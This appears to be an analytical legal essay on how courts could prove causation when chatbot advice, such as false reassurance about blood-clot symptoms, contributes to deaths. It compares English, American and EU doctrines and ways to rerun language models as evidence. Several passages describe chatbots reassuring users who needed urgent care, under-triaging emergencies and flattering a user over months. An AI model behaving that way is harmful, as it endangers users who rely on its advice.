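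A "black box" is a system whose inner workings nobody can follow, so even its developer may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. This often doesn't matter in a case about bad advice, because the chat log shows what the system told the user and the court can compare that answer with sound advice. The court cannot see how the user would have responded to sound advice, but it would have the same difficulty if a nurse had given the bad advice.

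Opacity matters when the alleged fault came earlier, in how the developer trained or tested the model. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test before releasing a chatbot. The claimant may have to prove that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it. The model's complexity can make this extra causal link very hard to prove. But an expert with access to the model can run the missing test, or put the same question to it a thousand times. No such test could show what would have happened to Mr Matthews without the five or six weeks at the second factory. Opacity in AI is often a problem of access and expense, which a court can address by ordering the developer to cooperate, without changing the rule on causation.

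The other obstacle is the requirement from *Wilsher* that the competing causes must work in the same way. A family in the blood-clot example could argue that the clot was the only cause of death and that the reassurance left the victim exposed to it for longer, as the missing shower left McGhee exposed to brick dust. *McGhee* gives this argument some support, but it would apply equally to a doctor who delays treatment, and the House of Lords has rejected claims of that kind. In *Gregg v Scott*, where a doctor told a man that his cancerous lump was harmless, Lord Hoffmann refused to extend *Fairchild*. He thought any general move from probable to possible causation should be left to Parliament.

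*Fairchild* would fit better if two chatbots had given a man false reassurance, he had certainly relied on one, and nobody could tell which. Every possible cause of his harm would then be someone's fault, as in the original case. Such cases are probably rare.

Even if English judges extended the rule to AI, they would probably not award full damages. Section 3 covers only mesothelioma, so *Barker* still governs everything else. The Court of Appeal followed it in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), applying *Fairchild* to a lung cancer that asbestos from several employers had probably caused and making each employer pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. On the same basis, a family in the blood-clot example would receive about $471,000. The English rule would then work much like proportional liability, and only a new Act of Parliament could change it to full liability.

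### Presuming that the user would have listened

Some American courts give claimants more limited help. When a manufacturer has failed to give an adequate warning, they presume that the user would have followed one, unless the manufacturer produces evidence to the contrary. This "heeding presumption" grew out of a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which allowed a seller who gives a warning to assume that buyers will read and heed it. Courts in Texas, New Jersey and several other states gave claimants the benefit of the same assumption. The New Jersey Supreme Court admitted in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), another asbestos case, that it was adopting the presumption for policy reasons and not because of evidence that people usually follow warnings.

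The presumption covers only the user's decision, so the claimant still has to prove that a different decision would have prevented the harm. But it can change the result because the claimant no longer has to prove both links. If each link is 70% likely, the probability of both is only 49%. If the court presumes the first, the claimant has to prove only the second, which is 70% likely.

In the blood-clot example, the presumption would raise the probability of causation above 50% for every victim, even without logs showing that the victim waited. The court would assume that all 1,000 users would have gone to hospital on sound advice, ignoring the 200 who would have stayed at home whatever the system told them. On that assumption, only 50 users would have died with sound advice. There were 170 deaths, so the probability of causation for each is 120/170, or 71%, and every family receives $1 million.

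A developer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the particular user. In *Raine*, OpenAI would point to the more than 100 times that, by its account, ChatGPT told the teenager to seek help. In other cases it might rely on the general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but a user who ignores that notice might still heed a specific warning that groin pain can be a sign of a clot.

California, where most of the chatbot lawsuits are, does not appear to have adopted the heeding presumption. A federal judge applying California law declined to use it in *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), in which a widow alleged that Pfizer had failed to warn of a risk of suicide from its antidepressant Zoloft. She lost because her husband's doctor had not read the warnings Pfizer did provide.

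The families suing OpenAI therefore have to prove what a better answer would have changed. But in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about electroconvulsive therapy, the California Supreme Court applied the prudent-person test from *Cobbs v. Grant* to a manufacturer's inadequate warning. Under that test, a family doesn't have to prove what was in one person's mind. The families could also cite *Haft*, but California courts have applied it sparingly.

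### The EU's new presumptions

The European Union will soon introduce presumptions that expressly apply to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. An existing chatbot will therefore stay under the old rules unless a later version counts as a new product.

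Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective.

Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but there are two ways to obtain a presumption of causation:

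- The claimant establishes that the product is defective, and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question".
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the causal link despite the disclosure of evidence, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely.

The defendant can rebut either presumption. The directive gives claimants this help because manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person", the National Law Review reports. EU law was already moving this way. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice let national judges rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence to infer that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without a scientific consensus, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*.

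The presumption based on typical damage looks more useful for claims about advice. If false reassurance about clots is a defect, a death from an untreated clot is the typical result. The presumption based on excessive difficulty seems to have been written with other cases in mind. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, whereas the difficulty with advice is usually to show what a person would have done. (The words "in particular" in the article do leave room for difficulties that are not technical.)

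The directive does not specify what a developer must do to rebut the presumptions, and how much they help will depend on this. In the blood-clot example, the developer can show a 53% probability that any given victim would have died anyway. If a national court accepts that as a rebuttal, the developer pays nothing, as under the ordinary test. German law normally requires someone rebutting a legal presumption to convince the judge that the opposite is true, and 53% would fall well short of that. Under the same directive, the developer could therefore pay nothing in one country and $170 million in another.

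Developers will also argue that bad advice is not a defective product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was injured. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. A claimant can answer that a newspaper only carries advice someone else wrote, while a chatbot's software is made to produce answers. That seems the better view, but no court has yet decided the question under the new directive.

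If a claimant gets past this point, the developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce that liability, though the user's own fault can reduce or eliminate it.

Every member state must adopt national laws to put the directive into effect by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by August Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has turned it into national law, although judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

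The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, expect the reform to lead to more claims.

British users will not benefit. The UK's strict liability law covers tangible goods, and the Taskforce thinks most chatbots fall outside it, as Mills & Reeve explain. A Londoner given the same bad answer as a Berliner would probably have to prove negligence, and then prove causation without a presumption.

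### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed a directive for claims based on fault. It would have eased the claimant's burden of proof and let courts demand evidence about AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, citing "No foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports. One parliamentary committee had already called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

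People harmed by AI advice probably lost little when the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. Its presumption would have linked the defendant's fault to the AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. The preamble also said there was no need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI system had only supplied information or advice, on the ground that causation in such cases was no harder to prove than in cases without AI. The difficulty does predate AI, but that is little help to claimants who cannot prove causation.

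### Paying $170 million for $80 million of harm

If courts applied full liability to the blood-clot example, the developer would pay $170 million, including $90 million to families whose relatives would have died anyway.

That $90 million stays the same however little the bad advice raises the risk, as long as a court regards the increase as material. The table keeps the background risk at 9% and changes only the effect of the bad advice on 1,000 users.

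| Risk of death with the fault | Harm caused | Paid under full liability | Paid for each $1 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | $5 million | $95 million | $19.00 |
| 10% | $10 million | $100 million | $10.00 |
| 17% | $80 million | $170 million | about $2.13 |
| 27% | $180 million | $270 million | $1.50 |

In effect, a developer that commits a small fault becomes liable for every death from the condition among people who received the bad advice. The requirement that the increase in risk be "material" gives the developer little protection. In *Sienkiewicz*, the employer argued that an increase should count only if it at least doubled the risk. Lord Phillips rejected that argument and left judges to decide case by case which increases are too small to matter.

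In *Fairchild*, Lord Bingham replied that if someone must suffer an injustice, it should be the party that broke its duty. This is persuasive when every possible cause was somebody's breach of duty, because then every victim was certainly wronged. It is less persuasive when 90 of the 170 victims died of a natural illness that sound advice would not have prevented. *Sienkiewicz* has the same weakness, since on the trial judge's figures Mrs Costello probably died because of asbestos in the general atmosphere.

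A presumption that the developer can rebut is easier to defend than automatic liability. If the developer can prove which victims went to hospital despite the reassurance, and which would have stayed at home even on sound advice, it defeats 70 of the 170 claims. It then pays $100 million, the same as under the ordinary test with the same evidence. The two rules differ only when evidence is missing. If a court knows only that each victim received the reassurance and died, and does not accept general statistics as a rebuttal, the developer pays $170 million under the presumption and nothing under the ordinary test.

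The usual argument for putting that risk on the defendant is that the defendant has better access to the evidence. This is true of how a model works and how often it gives a particular answer, but much less true of whether a man with chest pain hated hospitals, had ignored such pain before, or had a daughter who would have insisted on driving him to one. His family knows these things, and under a presumption they have little reason to volunteer the facts that hurt their case.

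## Can group statistics decide one person's case?

Every figure in the blood-clot example comes from counting deaths among a thousand users, but each family is suing over one death. Much of the disagreement over the four rules comes from whether a court can work out one victim's probability from the figures for a group. People who think it can will find proportional liability workable, while those who doubt it will want either to insist on better evidence or to make the developer bear the uncertainty.

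Courts have mostly faced this problem in toxic tort cases, where people blame an illness on a chemical or a drug. Doctors usually can't tell by examining a patient what started a cancer, so researchers compare how often the disease occurs in exposed and unexposed groups. A reliable difference helps to prove general causation (that the substance can cause the disease) but not specific causation (that it caused this patient's). The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005) explains in a draft comment on toxic substances that a group study can't show which members of the exposed group fell ill because of the exposure. The exception is a disease with practically only one cause, such as mesothelioma.

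### The doubling rule

The probability of causation passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2. If 10 in every 1,000 people develop a disease without exposure to a chemical and 20 in every 1,000 develop it with exposure, the exposure accounts for half of the cases among exposed people. If 21 develop it with exposure, the exposure accounts for more than half. Many American courts have therefore treated a doubled risk as the statistical equivalent of "more likely than not".

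The best-known example is the second appeal decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (*Daubert II*). Two children with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took between 1957 and 1982. Judge Alex Kozinski accepted that statistics can prove causation even when nobody understands the mechanism. He wrote that if 50 strangers fall ill after eating at the same restaurant, we can infer that something was wrong with the food, even if none is left to test.

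The children's evidence was much weaker than that. Their experts had reanalysed other scientists' studies, none of which had reported a link between Bendectin and birth defects. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), some experts asserted a statistically significant relationship, but none claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk. The court held that California law required a doubling and that the experts' testimony was inadmissible without it, so the children lost before any jury could hear the evidence.

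That decision came from a federal court, and its reading of California law does not bind the state judges hearing the cases against OpenAI. But a California appeal court took a similar view in *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a case about a diabetes drug and bladder cancer. The patient in that case had studies showing more than double the risk, and won. If a family in the blood-clot example offered only the overall death rates, which give a relative risk of 1.9, the developer would cite both decisions.

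### A contraceptive and a vaccine

*Marder*, the contraceptive case, is a less clear example of the rule than it first appears. Seventeen women sued G.D. Searle over an intrauterine device called the Copper 7. Dr. Daling, a researcher, had found a relative risk of pelvic inflammatory disease of 1.9 among women who had ever used a copper device, and 1.3 among women who had used only copper devices. The judge thought 1.3 was more relevant, which implies a 23% probability of causation. Its range of uncertainty ran from 0.6, a protective effect, to 3.0, a tripling of the risk. The women's lawyers relied on the top of the range, and the judge called this speculation.

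In *Marder v. G.D. Searle & Co* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 1986), the jury could not agree, and the judge then entered judgment for the company. Pressman's figures for the risk with the device, 3.9% and 5.7%, are 1.3 and 1.9 times a background rate of 3%. The judge did not find that the device had raised the risk. The women lost because they had not proved that the device could cause their injuries, so a rule of partial damages might not have helped them.

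The claimant in *Manko* had much stronger statistics. Louis Manko was vaccinated against swine flu on 20 October 1976. By 15 January 1977 he could not move his arms or legs, and doctors diagnosed Guillain-Barré syndrome. The government had agreed that he need not prove negligence, so its liability depended only on causation.

In *Manko v. United States* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri first found that Manko's symptoms had begun within three weeks of the injection, which the government conceded would establish causation. The judge then considered what would follow if the illness had begun only in January. Among vaccinated people, 29 cases had started between 11 and 16 weeks after the injection, against an expected 7.449, giving a relative risk of 3.89. Manko had also had a flu-like illness in early January that might have caused the syndrome by itself,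 and the judge's allowance for this reduced the relative risk to 3.396. The probability of causation was therefore 71%. The judge awarded $250,000 for pain and suffering, $275,000 for permanent disability, and medical expenses, with no reduction for the 29% probability that the injection was not the cause.

Manko's chance of winning on the statistics depended on how experts grouped other patients. The government's experts had analysed the same epidemic differently and found a raised risk for only six weeks after vaccination. That gave Manko, who fell ill at 13 weeks, a relative risk of about 1 and a probability of causation close to zero. The judge preferred the other analysis because doctors had reported fewer cases after the vaccination programme stopped in December, which made the later risk look smaller than it was.

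### A threshold or one piece of evidence

Geistfeld (2001), in *Scientific Uncertainty and Causation in Tort Law*, reports that a growing number of courts came to require a doubled risk after the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*. Courts still differed in 1997, when the Texas Supreme Court held in *Havner* that epidemiological evidence must show more than a doubling of risk and the Tennessee Supreme Court held in *McDaniel v. CSX* that a doubling was relevant but not required. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a lawyer's list of decisions on the subject, includes both cases.

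The reference manual that federal judges consult on scientific evidence has also changed its position. Its first edition, in 1994, gave a relative risk above 2.0 as the threshold for concluding that an agent had probably caused one person's disease. The second edition, in 2000, as quoted by Schachtman Law, called specific causation a legal question that epidemiology does not address, though it accepted that courts could adapt relative risks to the 50% standard. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) also says that epidemiology focuses on general causation.

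The current edition of the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes epidemiology as the study of whether exposure in a population is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. It encourages judges to combine epidemiology with toxicology, which tests how a substance harms animals or cells, and with exposure science, which estimates how much of the substance reached a person. For AI advice, the chat log is the closest equivalent to a measured exposure.

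Claimants can also lose before a court considers the size of the risk. In 2025 this happened to workers who had cleaned up after BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One of them, the claimant in *Ruffin v. BP*, blamed the oil for his prostate cancer. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of his expert on general causation, so he lost without any inquiry into what had caused his own illness. In clean-up cases the Fifth Circuit has also expected experts to identify how much exposure is harmful. If judges applied that requirement to chatbots, a claimant might have to show how many reassuring answers it takes to keep someone at home. The requirement would make little sense for a single false statement about a blood clot, but it would be reasonable where a family blames months of conversation for a delusion.

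The American Law Institute's draft calls a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate". Other evidence about whether the exposure caused the harm may make a relative risk below 2 sufficient or one above 2 insufficient. The draft lists dose, exposure to other causes, and personal characteristics such as age and health as ways a claimant may differ from the people in a study. An expert can also raise the probability that the exposure was the cause by ruling out other known causes.

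*Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992) shows how ruling out other causes can help prove causation. A widow blamed asbestos for her husband's colon cancer, and her expert relied on a relative risk of 1.55, which gives a probability of causation of only 35%. The expert added that the husband had none of several other risk factors, such as a family history of the disease. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a doubled risk was one piece of evidence among others, and sent the case back to the trial court. A relative risk of 1.55 means that asbestos added 55 cases to every 100 background cases. The probability would therefore pass 50% if the risk factors the husband lacked accounted for more than 45 of those 100. That is a demanding condition, but an expert can investigate whether it holds.

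Gentry, in *Damned Causation*, objects to requiring proof of a doubled risk. Research suggests that driving 1% faster raises the chance of a crash by about 2%. Under that rule, a jury could not blame speeding for a crash in a 70 mph zone unless the driver was doing 105 mph. Gentry thinks this is absurd, because a jury could reasonably blame a driver who was doing 90 mph.

The example does not quite refute the doubling rule. At 90 mph the driver is going about 29% too fast, so the risk of a crash is about 57% higher and the probability of causation is 36%. A court that knew only the speed should conclude that the crash would probably have happened anyway. Real juries know much more, because skid marks and witnesses help show whether a slower driver would have stopped in time. Gentry's objection is strongest against courts that use the group figure to keep such evidence from a jury.

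Gentry distinguishes harms that leave evidence of whether they were avoidable from harms that leave none. Deaths after AI advice fall between the two, because the evidence varies from case to case. A log may show that the user asked for directions to the hospital and then changed his mind after a reassuring answer, or a post-mortem may show a clot so large that treatment would have failed. In other cases, the only evidence will be a short conversation and the death itself.

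### An average of 0% and 80%

In the blood-clot example, the probability of causation is 47% for a victim about whom the court knows nothing beyond the reassurance and the death. But the 170 victims were not all alike:

| Victims | Deaths | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Went to hospital despite the reassurance | 20 | 0% |
| Would have waited even on sound advice | 50 | 0% |
| Waited because of the reassurance | 100 | 80% |
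| All victims | 170 | 47% |

No victim belongs to a group whose probability is 47%. Even the 80% is an average over clots that doctors could and could not have treated. With perfect knowledge, we could keep dividing the victims into smaller groups until every group's probability was either 0% or 100%.

This suggests that the 47% figure reflects what the court knows and is not a fact about the victim. If so, a court can still use it, since judges always decide on incomplete evidence. But the court should use the narrowest group for which it has reliable data, and be wary of an average that one more fact would change a great deal.

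Some philosophers think that a group statistic should not decide a case even when it exceeds 50%. L. Jonathan Cohen's example from 1977 is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organiser picks one spectator and sues him for the price of a ticket. The probability that he sneaked in is 50.1%, yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose. If that probability were enough, the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators and collect from them all, including the 499 who paid.

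In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the highest court in Massachusetts took a similar view. A bus forced a woman's car off the road at night, and her main evidence that it belonged to the defendant was that only the defendant had a licence to run buses along that street. The court held that this was not enough to send the case to a jury.

The rodeo comparison is only partly fair to families in the blood-clot example. The rodeo spectator may have done nothing wrong, but the developer gave every victim false reassurance, so statistics are needed only to show whether that fault caused the harm. The rodeo organiser could also have kept ticket stubs as better evidence. People who sue over chemicals often have no better evidence than statistics, and if courts refused to use statistics in those cases, nobody could win one.

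Families suing over AI advice can less often argue that statistics are the only evidence available. They may have chat logs, phone records and relatives who know how the victim felt about hospitals. If they could produce such evidence but offer only death rates, a court has good reason to be sceptical. It has the same reason to be sceptical of a developer that holds the logs but relies on averages. English judges have not settled how far a doubled risk can prove causation by itself. Several discussed the question in *Sienkiewicz*, an asbestos case, but disagreed. They did not need to decide it because the special rule for mesothelioma applied.

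### Illnesses that would have come later

The formula can give too low a probability even for a typical member of the group, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in the late 1980s. It counts only the cases that an exposure adds to the total. But an exposure may also make a patient ill earlier, and this does not change the total if the patient would have developed the illness during the study period anyway.

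Suppose that over ten years 100 of every 1,000 unexposed people develop a disease, and 110 of every 1,000 exposed people do. The formula gives a probability of causation of 10/110, or 9%. The exposure may have had no effect on the other 100 patients. But it may also have made all 110 fall ill earlier than they otherwise would have, in which case it harmed every one of them and the true probability is 100%. The number of cases is the same either way. Data on when people fell ill can show that some cases came earlier, but usually can't identify which ones.

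Geistfeld argues that courts should not insist on a doubled risk, partly because it is uncertain how cancers develop. In his view, a claimant's study need only show an increase large enough to make the defendant's conduct wrongful. Greenland and Robins's point does not support going that far, because they showed only that the probability of causation may be higher than the formula gives, and a claimant normally has to prove that it is higher.

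The point has a limited effect on the blood-clot example. Of the 100 victims who waited because of the reassurance and died, 20 would have died in hospital anyway. If treatment would have kept those 20 alive for another month, the reassurance hastened all 100 deaths. The probability that it hastened any given victim's death is then 100/170, or 59%, so a family with no logs could now pass the ordinary test.

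The probability that the reassurance cost the victim a month or more of life is 59%, but the probability that it cost the victim decades is 47%. A careful court would therefore award damages for the month and refuse the rest. The objection matters much more for slow diseases such as cancer, where an exposure may have brought the illness forward by many years and nobody can say how many.

### Why the range runs from 47% to 100%

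A second gap in the formula is that it doesn't account for people whom the fault saved. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, in *Differential Etiology*, describe group studies as searches for "the effects of causes". A court has to work in the other direction, from a death to its cause. Even a perfect experiment only partly solves this problem, because each person receives either the bad advice or the sound advice, and nobody can observe what the other advice would have done to them.

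In 2000 the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how much a perfect experiment can establish. Suppose researchers assign people at random to bad or sound advice. Let p1 be the risk of harm with the bad advice and p0 the risk with sound advice. If nothing else is known, the probability of causation must lie between these limits:

lower limit = (p1 − p0) ÷ p1

upper limit = (1 − p0) ÷ p1, or 1 if that is smaller

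The lower limit is zero if the bad advice did not raise the risk. In the blood-clot example, p1 is 17% and p0 is 9%. The lower limit is 8/17, or 47%, the same figure the ordinary formula gives. The upper limit is 100%, because 91/17 is more than 1.

The range is wide because the same death rates fit very different stories about the thousand users. The table shows the two extremes.

| | Reassurance saved nobody | Reassurance saved as many as possible |
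|---|---|---|
| Would die with either answer | 90 | 0 |
| Would die only with reassurance | 80 | 170 |
| Would die only with sound advice | 0 | 90 |
| Would survive with either answer | 830 | 740 |
| Probability of causation | 47% | 100% |

In both columns, 170 people die with reassurance and 90 die with sound advice. In the left column, reassurance causes 80 deaths and prevents none. In the right column, it causes 170 deaths and prevents the deaths of 90 other people. An experiment cannot distinguish the two cases because it shows only the difference between deaths caused and deaths prevented.

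The upper limit on the probability of causation falls below 100% when the harm is common, because bad advice can't kill more people than would have survived with sound advice. In *Herskovits*, the cancer case, the risk of death was 61% with a prompt diagnosis and 75% with a late one. If we treat those figures as the results of a trial, 39 of every 100 patients would have survived with a prompt diagnosis, so the delay can have caused at most 39 of the 75 deaths. The probability of causation then lies between 19% and 52%.

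The ordinary formula gives the exact figure for a victim about whom the court knows only what it knows about the group, provided that the two groups are comparable and the bad advice never saved anyone who would have died after sound advice. The second condition is often safe to assume for a poisonous chemical, but less so for advice. For example, anti-clotting drugs can cause fatal bleeding, so staying at home might save a few people.

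Even a few such people would change the result. If reassurance saved six of the thousand users, it must have caused 86 deaths, because the net increase is 80. The probability of causation would then be 86/170, or just over 50%, and every family would pass the ordinary test. A family's lawyer might therefore want to prove that hospital treatment sometimes kills people, even though the case is about a failure to send someone to hospital.

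The right-hand column is only a mathematical possibility. Reassurance could have saved 90 people only if everyone who would have died after sound advice would have survived after bad advice. That is implausible, because some of them would have stayed at home with either answer. Medical evidence could rule out most of the range, and Tian and Pearl showed that data on what people do outside an experiment can sometimes narrow it further.

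The burden of proof determines which side the remaining doubt hurts. Under the ordinary test, a family that cannot show that the reassurance saved anyone can prove only a 47% probability that it caused the death, and loses. Under a presumption of causation, the developer can claim a 53% probability that the victim would have died anyway, but only if the court accepts that the bad advice never saved a life, which the family can dispute. Under proportional liability, a judge who used the lower limit of 47% would not overcharge the developer across all cases if the death rates were right, but might undercharge it.

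### The social media verdict

Doctors know how a blood clot kills, but with psychological harm the parties often dispute even general causation. The nearest test so far has come from lawsuits over social media addiction, in which young people and their families allege that features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback caused compulsive use and mental illness. Most of the research compares heavy users with lighter ones, so the companies can argue that unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online, rather than the reverse.

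Before the first trial in the California state litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl largely rejected the companies' attempts to exclude the claimants' causation experts, leaving the jury to weigh the disagreement about the research. In *Daubert II*, by contrast, the judges themselves decided that the experts' evidence was inadequate.

The claimant in the first trial was a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She said she had started using YouTube and Instagram as a young child and later developed depression and suicidal thoughts. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed her troubled home life, much as OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier risk factors. The jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. They also had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw, because federal law generally protects platforms from liability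 for what other people post.

In March 2026 the jury found against both companies. It awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and added $3 million in punitive damages. In June the trial court upheld the verdict.

The 70% and 30% are shares of responsibility between two defendants, not probabilities that either caused the harm. The jurors heard general evidence from researchers and specific evidence about one young woman's life, and decided whether they were persuaded, without having to estimate a probability of causation. Their approach is the one the American Law Institute's draft recommends for using group studies, and it suggests that a claimant with a strong personal history can win without a precise figure for the risk.

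One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and K.G.M.'s case differed from most chatbot cases in ways that could help either side. She had used the products for years and could describe their effects to the jury herself, while the families of people who have died must rely on records. But the jurors had to ignore the content she saw, which may have been the most vivid evidence of harm. In a chatbot case, the alleged fault is usually what the chatbot said, and claimants argue that its words are the company's own product rather than a stranger's post. If judges agree, jurors will be able to read exactly what the system told the user.

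That would help most where the dispute is about influence, as in *Raine*. It would help Scott Winters less, because he also needs a doctor's evidence about how patients like him usually fare with earlier treatment.

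## Can the effect of AI advice be measured?

To measure the effect of the AI advice in Scott Winters's case, a court would have to estimate what a sound AI system would have told him, how he would have responded, and whether that response would have prevented the embolism. Experts can already say a good deal about how AI systems answer, and doctors know a lot about blood clots, but there is less evidence about what people do after reading an answer.

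### Rerunning the conversation

If a man describes the signs of a clot to an AI, a doctor can testify that he should have gone to hospital, and the court needs no experiment. The court does need an experiment if the alleged fault is a skipped safety test, because the version of the AI that the developer would have released after the test might sometimes have given the same bad answer.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experts to investigate such questions by reviewing the prompts and generating different scenarios, according to Mills & Reeve. In the simplest test, the expert gives the original model the chat log from before the bad answer, repeats this 1,000 times, and counts how often the model gives false reassurance. The expert then does the same with the safer version of the model.

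Each would need to be run more than once, because a language model's output is partly random. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a reassuring answer one time and an urgent one the next.

Suppose the original model gives false reassurance in 600 of the 1,000 runs and the safer version does so in 350. Researchers who study what a model would have written if something had been different, known as "counterfactual" text, disagree about what these rates imply for a user who received the reassurance.

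Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends the obvious method, which is to run the model again and look at the results. The safer version gave sound advice in 650 runs, so the probability that it would have given this user sound advice is 65%. On this view, the answer the user actually received has no bearing on the figure. The method needs only access to the model, so it works on commercial systems whose code is secret. (Beckers discusses changes to the prompt and leaves changes to the model itself for later work, but the reasoning seems to carry over.)

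The alternative is to hold the random element in the model's output constant. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) treats this element as a set of noise values and reuses them after making a change. In the paper's example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues normally, it writes something unrelated. When the noise values are also kept, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender, which preserves the pattern of the original answer.

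If we apply this method to a single choice between reassurance and a warning, the safer version reassures only when the original would have too. The user received one of the original's 600 reassurances. The safer version would also have reassured in 350 of those cases and would have warned in the other 250, so the probability that it would have given the user sound advice is 250/600, or 42%. Tian and Pearl's formula gives the same figure as the lower limit for these numbers.

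So the family could pass the ordinary test at this stage with one method and fail it with the other. The but-for test changes only the fault, which is a reason to keep the random draw constant. But it isn't clear that a draw made for one model is informative about a differently trained one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also points out that methods of this kind always make the words the model actually produced more likely, which would tend to help the developer in a lawsuit.

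Reusing the noise values also requires the developer to have stored the state of its random number generator. Chatzi and colleagues explain that the same starting seed is not enough if the length of the input has changed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a way to infer the noise from the finished text, but the method requires access to the model's probabilities. Courts will probably rely on plain reruns, and developers' experts will have a respectable argument for the lower figure.

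### What a rerun has to reproduce

The question a user types is only part of what a model receives. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other sources of variation, including stored memories, retrieved documents, hidden instructions, the model version and web search results. An expert who types Winters's last question into a fresh chat is therefore testing a different input from the one the chatbot received after months of conversation.

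Hardware also matters, though less, because a provider's computers process many users' requests together and the size of the batch can slightly alter the calculations. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these effects are negligible for tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. They should hardly matter if a model almost always reassures the user, but they could change the answer if it is about as likely to reassure as not.

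Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. An exact replay would help to show that a disputed log is genuine, but determining what a safer system would have produced still requires the comparison.

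In a long conversation, once the safer version gives its first different answer, the rest of the log no longer reliably shows what the user would have written, because the user wrote those later messages in reply to the original system. Better engineering cannot solve this problem. Nobody knows what Winters would have typed next if he had read in the first week that his symptoms needed a scan. An expert could have another AI system play the part of the user, but the result would then depend on how well that system imitated him. Reruns are therefore much better evidence about one false statement than about months of alleged flattery.

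The original model may also be gone. OpenAI says the version that Sam Nelson used is no longer available, which may mean only that the public can't use it. If the company has kept a copy, a court could order it to run the tests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) explain in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs has to cope with unannounced updates and has no established way to verify which version was running on a given day. A business that deploys someone else's model can inspect its own logs and instructions, while the provider can also examine the model's training data and internal calculations.

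Testing a current model would be a poor substitute. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compared 22 models on real cases. When choosing between professional care and self-care, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended professional care in every case, whether or not it was needed, while o4-mini recommended it in 85% of the cases that needed it. A family would like the court to compare the faulty chatbot with a system that sends everyone to a doctor, but a developer can reasonably reply that such a system is of little use.

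The rate of bad answers also depends on how researchers ask the questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which Winters's lawyers cite, tested ChatGPT Health on 60 invented cases under 16 conditions. The system recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, though it handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were nearly 12 times as high when friends or family had played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

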